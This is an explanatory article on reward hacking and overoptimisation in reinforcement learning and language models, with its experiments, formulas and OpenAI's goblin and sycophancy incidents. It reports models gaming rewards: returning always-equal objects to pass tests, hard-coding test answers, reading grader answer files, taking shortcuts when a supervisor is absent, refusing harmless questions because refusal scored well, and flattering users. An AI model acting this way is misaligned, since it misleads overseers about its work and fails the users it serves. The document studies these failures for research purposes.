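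In the glucose simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues set the true reward for a patient who is short of money and wants the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment still cost more overall. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer that treatment anyway, in which case the proxy described the goal better than the true reward did.

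The shooting penalty in Riverraid was harmless. Larger networks flew more skilfully, shot less and survived longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. A frozen plane scores very well on the proxy, which rewards surviving and not shooting.

### Why a good early correlation gives little protection

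Agents hacked even proxies that were strongly correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues took one policy from the first 1% of training and another from the point where proxy reward was highest, ran each 30 times, and measured the correlation between the two rewards across the runs. The correlation was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones, but still high. It was negative in only one of the four cases they tested, the merge with average speed as its proxy.

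The correlation between proxy and true rewards gave some indication of hacking, since the negatively correlated proxy led to the most hacking and some very highly correlated ones led to none. But this correlation compares runs of a single policy, while training changes the policy. Suppose an early policy's runs earn proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 5, 6 and 7, respectively. After training, the runs earn proxy rewards of 7, 8 and 9 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect both times, but the average true reward has fallen from 6 to 2.

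A correlation from early training also covers only the situations that an unskilled agent reaches, as the early comparisons in Pong did. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where the proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training but then becomes unreliable on unfamiliar outputs.

### Can a trusted policy expose a bad one?

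In practice, designers may rarely or never see the true reward, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognise a bad policy without it. The detector compared the policy with a trusted one whose behaviour people had already found acceptable. They used small or medium-sized networks as the trusted policies because those had not hacked their rewards.

Each detector ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situation. It measured the difference with one of two standard distances between probability distributions, Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger, and then took either the mean or the range of that distance over the run. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one (50% for guessing).

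| Task and type of error | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The best detector for COVID was the worst for the merge task with the wrong scope, and a designer without the true reward couldn't tell which to use. A basic difficulty is that distance from a trusted policy measures how unusual a policy is rather than how bad it is, so a policy that improves on the trusted one will also look suspicious.

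The scores are imprecise because the five tasks had only 74 policies in total. The first row is based on seven bad policies and three acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs, so 81.0% and 76.2% differ by a single pair. One of the three researchers decided which policies were bad by comparing their true rewards, and left out the ambiguous ones. Leaving those out probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

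The larger limitation is that none of the nine proxies was a learned reward. A hand-written formula contains its designer's mistakes, but a learned reward can also have errors that nobody chose, as Tien and colleagues' feeding robot showed. The effect of capability may also differ with learned rewards. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models on learned rewards in 2022, a larger policy did not exploit the reward more than a smaller one.

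### Training larger language models on a flawed reward

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report the recent result closest to that of Pan and colleagues. They trained language models to solve programming problems and rewarded them according to the share of tests they passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They called a solution a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of a complete set. Researchers measure a language model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and write 7B for seven billion.

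By the end of training, the 1.5B model hacked 8% of the time, the 7B model 48% and the 14B model 65%. Beigi and colleagues describe the pattern as threshold-like, but three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steady increase. The 14B model's score on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 49% about 100 steps into training and then fell to 12%.

They also found a warning sign during training, which is encouraging because behaviour had changed so suddenly in the earlier experiments. They showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a weak test would accept it, and how it might pass that test. At some points in training, the model hacked less than 5% of the time but often answered all three questions well. Twenty steps later, it hacked 37% of the time on average. When it hacked as rarely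 but answered poorly, it hacked 5% of the time on average twenty steps later.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that hacking instead fell with size in models that answer questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones, but the reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model, used as a judge, classed 42.6% of the 2B model's answers as hacks, compared with 33.2% at 4B, 19.1% at 8B and 18.3% at 32B.

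With the bad reward, however, the judge still rated 54.9% of the 32B model's answers as worse than those the model gave before reinforcement learning. A better reward, which also compared answers with a reference answer, raised the average rating at every size. The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. With DAPO, hacking fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B, but with RLOO it stayed at 67% to 68%.

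Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found mixed results in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. They converted the grids to text and trained models from 1.5B to 14B parameters on the visible reward, while a hidden reward measured how well the models did what the designer wanted. In the Boat Race grid, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but the visible reward comes from crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The 7B and 14B models earned about 22 points of visible reward this way and almost no hidden reward.

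Driving proper laps instead of looping would have barely changed these models' visible reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without training it on the task, drove proper laps and earned about 24 visible points and 48 hidden ones. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to early competence, because a language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward at once, so it never tries a full lap. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't prevent similar behavior in another grid, where models tried other routes for a while and then settled on the same shortcut.

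That grid, Absent Supervisor, has a short route through a tile that carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. The hidden reward counts the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. The two smallest models ended with a hidden reward near zero. Two of the three 7B runs reached a hidden reward of about 10 and a visible reward of about 25, while the 14B model reached about 25 and 40. Larger models did better on the true reward, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues found. But the gap between the two rewards was about 15 at both 7B and 14B, which suggests that the 14B model was better at reaching the goal but still took the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14B runs before training had settled, so the final figures could differ.

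### Ability to cheat and ability to do the work

These results conflict less if greater capability makes a model better both at finding exploits and at doing the task as intended. Which effect is larger would then depend on how hard the exploits are to find and how hard the task is.

Some exploits take skill. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. The file was easy to find at the lowest of six difficulty levels, and encrypted and buried among many folders at the highest. The average rate of hacking fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the models read the file every time at the lowest level and never at any other. The loopholes in Beigi and colleagues' experiment also took some knowledge of programming, which may be why the 1.5B model seldom used them. The exploit in Yao and colleagues'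 experiment was refusing to answer a question, which takes no such knowledge. That would explain why hacking did not rise with model size in their experiment, although not why it fell.

A model that can't do the task may have no way to earn a reward except by hacking. In *Kevin* (2025), a project to train models to write fast code for graphics chips, a 7B model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. Correct solutions were so rare that the copies were probably the only attempts that earned anything. Many training algorithms amplify the problem because they compare each attempt with others at the same task and divide by the spread of the rewards. If one attempt in eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, that attempt gets a training signal of about 2.6. If four in eight succeed, each gets a signal of 1. A lone hack therefore gets a stronger training signal than any one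 of several honest successes. In *Kevin*, switching to a more capable 32B model reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Harder tasks have a similar effect on finished models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks with shortcuts available, such as reading an answer file meant for the grader. Thaman then made the tasks harder to complete honestly, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models took shortcuts more often. OpenAI's o3, for example, saw its rate rise from 11.8% to 19.6%.

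In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build whole programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though never zero. The worst gaps (at the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

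Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests, which is plainly a hack. But an agent that isn't hacking will also show a gap if the features it writes break when combined. Some of the stronger models' advantage on this benchmark probably comes from better programming.

### Equally able models can behave very differently

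Another problem with comparing finished models is that companies train them differently. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of the standard tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus took no shortcuts and o3 took them 11.8% of the time. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base model differed even more. The one trained mainly on example answers took shortcuts 0.6% of the time, and the one trained by reinforcement learning alone took them 13.9% of the time.

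Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, made the same comparison with four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first that had received further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This training raised the rate at which models exploited flawed instructions by 32% to 170%, even though the tests differed from the training tasks. Greater skill may explain part of the increase, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tests to cheat. Letting a trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested exploited flawed instructions more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one test in which more reasoning reduced exploitation.

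The relationship between capability and cheating also differs between two coding benchmarks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more on realistic software tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of these tasks, but on only 2.9% of a set of shorter puzzles altered in the same way. Within Anthropic's Claude family, newer, more capable models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The benchmark counts only successful cheating, so it can understate how often weaker models try to cheat.

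In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found the same decline among Anthropic's reasoning models on hard programming puzzles, but no significant trend over time across all developers. They warn that a fixed set of puzzles can't show whether hacking has become rarer or has moved to harder tasks. Thaman's results slightly support the second possibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut on his standard tasks but took one on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones, respectively, although neither increase is statistically significant by itself.

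## How much optimisation can a learned reward bear?

The 14B model that Beigi and colleagues trained on an incomplete test suite performed best about 100 steps into training. Its true performance then fell while its reward kept rising. In many runs on a learned reward, proxy reward and true reward similarly rise together at first, and then true reward peaks and falls. Researchers call the stage after the peak overoptimisation. When it begins depends on how accurate the learned reward is, and so partly on how much feedback was used to train it. Research from September 2026 suggests that the benefit a learned reward can deliver grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If so, losing most of the feedback would reduce that benefit only slightly, provided that the designer also optimised less.

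### A stand-in for the true reward

Plotting the curve requires a true reward to measure against, and paying people to judge answers at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised language models against them. Because the gold model could score any answer cheaply, they could track the true reward throughout optimisation.

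The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers to a prompt and the answer with the highest reward model score is kept, which leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, PPO adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

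$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the starting model gives a particular answer 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 nats for the best of 100 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

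One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The score it gave its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

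### Where the peak comes

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each method. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls the early rise, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the peak is at $d = 5$, or 25 nats. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at about $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are invented for illustration.

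| $d$ | KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 |

Nobody could reach this best-of-n peak in practice, because 25 nats would require choosing among about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. They had chosen the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, so it correctly predicted the rest. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start, where its slope is infinite.

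Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and it also took more KL to overoptimise, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but the formula for reinforcement learning is still useful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold reward, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

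### Bigger reward models and more comparisons

Gold reward peaked higher with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the reward model's size while $\beta$ shrank smoothly, so the curve bent down later. Policy size mattered much less. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, and given the mixed results from newer models, it may not generalise.

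Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, where guessing would give 0.693. Three more passes over the same comparisons only lowered it to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much.

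They did estimate how much gold reward fresh feedback might add. If designers retrain the reward model $k$ times during optimisation, the formula predicts an extra $\beta d \log k$. With the constants above, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a peak of 1.8. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, which they did not test. The gain may not be automatic, since the policy of Tien and colleagues' robot stayed poor through 50 rounds of fresh comparisons.

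### Why the curve turns

Random error alone would not make gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, where the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, half a point of gold reward. For the curve to turn down, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves into unfamiliar territory, or the two rewards have to conflict systematically. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps.

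Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. For one decision among three actions, it is the triangle from Skalse and colleagues' theorem. Each reward rises fastest in one fixed direction across this shape. In the interior, a learner can move in the proxy's direction, and if that is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, true reward rises too. Eventually the learner reaches a face, where the probability of some action has dropped to zero and can't drop further. It then has to move along the face, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

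For example, suppose three actions have true rewards (3, 1, 0) and proxy rewards (2, 3, 0). The directions of the two rewards are 60° apart. A learner that starts by choosing at random and always follows the steepest route ends up as follows.

| Stage | Probabilities of the three actions | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Reaches the edge | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
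| Finish | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 |

The learner first stops taking the last action, which has the lowest value under both the proxy and the true reward. After that, it can gain more proxy reward only by replacing the first action with the second, which lowers the true reward to below its starting value.

Larger environments have many faces, and each time optimisation turns at one, the true reward can start to fall. The proxy reward also climbs more slowly after each turn, and the true reward is more likely to fall when the proxy climbs slowly, so the risk grows as optimisation continues. The risk is smaller when the directions of the proxy and true rewards are closer.

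Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxy rewards in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of environment and reward. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random one, so we can't infer from this figure how often the same thing happens with rewards learned from people.

### A rule for when to stop

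The same geometry gives a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall. The designer needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Let $m$ be the proxy's steepest slope, meaning the most proxy reward a learner can gain per unit of distance between visit counts. Training should stop at the first step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < m \sin\theta$$

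If a step raises the proxy reward so slowly that it points more than $90^\circ - \theta$ away from the proxy, some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy is more than $90^\circ$ from the step. Taking the step would lower that reward.

In the example, $m$ is 2.16, and with $\theta = 60°$ the threshold is 1.87. The slope is 2.16 on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops the learner at the edge, where the true reward peaks. But if the designer wrongly believed that the rewards were at most 15° apart, the threshold would be 0.56, which is below the second slope, so the learner would continue to the end and lose all the true reward it had gained.

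With a correct angle, the rule prevented every fall in true reward in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. But on average it also lost between about 10% of the reward (in random environments) and 44% (in a grid with a cliff along one side). Most of the runs had no fall to prevent, and the rule often stops a learner whose true reward would have kept rising, because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle.

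The rule also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that designers might estimate the angle from the amount of data used to learn the reward, but give no formula.

### What more feedback buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the number of comparisons $M$ and the KL budget $K$ limit performance together. They conclude that the best attainable gain grows roughly like

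$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

A designer is limited by whichever is scarcer, the budget or the comparisons. Ten times as much feedback adds only 2.3 to $\log M$.

They derived this from a simple model in which every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards and so earns the average. They proved that no policy can beat that average by more than

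$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof sets two separate upper limits. The first comes from the limit on KL divergence. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by $g$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of $g^2/2$ nats, so a limit of 8 nats allows a gain of at most 4 standard deviations.

The second ceiling comes from the feedback. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The feedback gives no information about any other response, so the expected reward from choosing one is only average. Even if the feedback revealed the exact reward of every compared response, the policy could do no better than pick the best relevant one. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

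Aouad and colleagues also showed that a good choice of comparisons can come close to these ceilings. Comparing every pair within a small group of responses ranks the whole group, so the policy can pick from the top. The gain has the same form when the labels are noisy.

They tested the part about feedback with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. The gold model compared 300 pairs of answers for each of up to 1,000 prompts, giving between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward its choices reached.

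With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When noise changed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, however, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two curves are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

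The fits used the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurred. The search also stopped at about 8 nats, well below 12.6. The advice to let the budget grow with $\log M$ therefore rests mainly on the theory.

### One-twelfth of the comparisons

Suppose a designer's comparisons are cut from 300,000 to 25,000. $\log M$ falls from 12.6 to 10.1, so the limit on the gain falls by only about 10%. The budget should shrink by log 12, or about 2.5 nats, which in best-of-n sampling roughly means choosing among a twelfth as many responses. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the limit on the gain falls by about 22%, but the budget shrinks by the same amount as before.

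In the caregiver simulation, a learner whose reward model had a twelfth of the data began walking in loops, which seems worse than a 10% loss. Nothing limited how far that learner optimised its reward model, and the law only limits how much a policy can gain by using feedback well, not how much it can lose by optimising too far.

Under the best-of-n formula, a slightly worse reward model does most of its extra damage to a policy that was already overoptimised. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.11 lowers the peak gold reward by 9%, from 2.5 to 2.27, and moves the peak from 25 nats to about 21. A designer who stops at the new peak therefore loses little. At 144 nats, the same change lowers the gold reward from −2.4 to −3.8.

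The model behind the law doesn't include this damage. To show that the gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues used an ideal proxy that gives the average reward to every response not covered by the feedback. This proxy doesn't favour unfamiliar responses, so extra optimisation eventually stops helping but does no harm. A trained network may favour them. For example, the spoon-feeding robot's learned reward kept rising behind the person's head, where there was almost no data.

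In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme version of this problem, in which a very capable agent maximises a reward that contains little information about what people want. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller would probably just fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to get it. The paper argues that making such a reward safe would take an impractically large amount of information, but that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would produce valuable outcomes. Pairwise comparisons supply information slowly, at most one bit each, so 25,000 of them carry no more than about 3 kilobytes.

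### Where the simple model may fail

In Aouad and colleagues' model, the reward of one response gives no information about any response outside the comparisons. Real reward models do better when they learn general rules, as the ISR model did with its caregiver's simple rule, so the 10% figure isn't even a rough guide to the caregiver simulation. Aouad and colleagues' model also assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores for all four prompts they examined were skewed towards low values. They used no human labels and trained no policies.

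The size of the rarest errors could matter more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL budget can fail completely when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one answer in a million is overrated by at least 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of proxy reward and uses only about 0.08 nats, even if its answers are no better than before. If the proxy scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same 0.08 nats could raise the average score by at most 0.4 points.

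Kwa and colleagues showed that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the budget can make true reward arbitrarily high, provided that true reward has no upper limit. They found that the scores one 7B reward model gave to 16,000 answers from a language model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings that the reward model overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would need more than 13 nats to gain about 0.02 points, because the language model would almost never write that string by itself. This helps explain how a reward model can prefer gibberish to GPT-5's answers and still be useful within a budget. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so their result for light-tailed errors may not hold in practice.

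### Reward models that answer in words

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) supports some of these findings and does not settle others. The study trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Each judge read two stories and wrote which was better. The gold reward was a 32B judge trained on votes for stories on Reddit.

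The same overoptimisation pattern appeared in a run where a 4B writer learned from a 4B judge that reasoned before it decided. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer's Elo rating rose from 1808 to 1971 according to this judge but fell from 803 to 501 according to the gold judge. The two scales are separate, so only the directions of change can be compared. Larger judges generally trained better writers, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest. A judge's accuracy on held-out stories was a poor predictor of how good a writer it would train, since a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

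Larger writers also peaked earlier when they learned from a reasoning judge. The 8B writer peaked at around step 130 and the 4B writer at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size, but they compared peaks by KL rather than by training steps, so the results may not conflict.

The study can't confirm the law about feedback, because Raychev and colleagues didn't vary the number of comparisons. It also doesn't identify a safe budget. When they loosened the restraint on how far the writer could move, the writer's best gold rating rose from 357 to 1122. Even at the loosest setting, the writer moved only about 0.9 nats, and earlier smoothing had made that measurement imprecise.

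The gold judge is itself a learned reward, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a gold reward can't reveal the errors it shares with its proxies. In seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge rated writers higher when they were trained with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning. But when another, larger model compared stories from two of those settings, it preferred these writers' stories in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of the two settings, 94% of their stories began with the same line.

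## Does this happen in language models trained from feedback?

This happens in both products and experiments. OpenAI has described two cases where ChatGPT picked up a habit nobody had asked for because training rewarded it. Several versions kept mentioning goblins, and an earlier one flattered its users. In a controlled study from August 2026, a model's answers to medical questions kept getting higher scores from the judge used in training, while a stronger judge's scores peaked and then fell. Researchers disagree more about what such a model learns, especially whether it ever comes to pursue the reward itself.

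### The rater as caregiver

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their simulation with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make language models more helpful and less harmful. The human annotators who compare pairs of answers correspond to the caregiver, and the reward model fitted to their choices corresponds to the ISR model.

| | Caregiver simulation | Language model trained from human feedback |
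|---|---|---|
| Source of feedback | A caregiver who rewards individual steps | Annotators who compare whole answers |
| What the learner trains on at first | The caregiver's own rewards | Large amounts of text, then example answers |
| When the learned reward takes over | When the caregiver leaves | When reinforcement learning begins |
| When the learned reward stops teaching | Never | When training ends |

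Annotators can't judge every answer that a language model tries during reinforcement learning, so the reward model scores them instead. The caregiver's departure therefore corresponds to this stage of training, and a half-learned reward can do damage here, well before the public sees the model.

The comparison stops holding once the developer releases the model. The ISR model stays with the learner and keeps training it, whereas developers normally release a language model without its reward model. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws the same distinction between agents with a training cut-off, which act but no longer learn after deployment, and continual learners such as people, who act and learn at the same time. A chatbot with a bad habit will keep it after release, but unlike the looping in the grid, the habit won't get stronger with use.

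In harder grids, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested a learner that stopped training when the caregiver left, much like a released chatbot. It coped to some extent, but a learner that kept training on a good ISR model did significantly better, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's real rewards. Releasing a chatbot without its reward model protects against further hacking but gives up that kind of adaptation.

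That protection covers a single model, but developers also train new models on the answers of earlier ones. A habit can then pass from model to model even after the reward that caused it is no longer used.

### Where the goblins came from

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

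A second investigation led to a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. One option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be a playful, wise and enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Part of this came from the instructions, which called for playful language. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, a playful mentor, but without OpenAI realizing it, the reward tended to score the answers with those words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

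The extra reward didn't have to be large, because training applies it repeatedly. If each update raised the odds of a creature metaphor by 10%, a made-up figure, the odds would be about 117 times as high after 50 updates.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Some of the model's answers then became example answers for later training. In the examples for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

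OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction for the model's use in Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI told the model twice never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

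It is less clear whether the fault lay in the gap between what people want and their feedback or in the gap between their feedback and the reward. OpenAI refers to a "reward signal" but does not explain how it produced the scores. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it a reward model. If that is right, the gap between feedback and reward is the more likely cause. Playful answers may have contained more creatures, and the reward model may have learned to reward the creatures themselves, as the Reacher arm's reward model learned to reward speed.

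But the raters may also have liked the goblins. OpenAI concedes that a single one could be charming. The joke becomes tiresome only with repetition, and a reward that scores one answer at a time can't reflect how often the user has already heard it. In that case, every rating could be right and the trained model could still overuse the joke.

Neither gap explains why the goblins appeared without the Nerdy instructions, since the Nerdy reward did not apply in those cases. That part of the failure came from how the policy generalised.

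OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblin references disappeared, which weakens its evidence. The audit also worked only because someone already suspected particular words. No test score had dropped, and a habit harder to search for than the word "goblin" might have lasted longer.

### A model that agreed too much

The sycophancy case was more serious, and OpenAI noticed it within days of releasing an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the default personality was meant to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and its published guidelines for its models discourage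 sycophancy.

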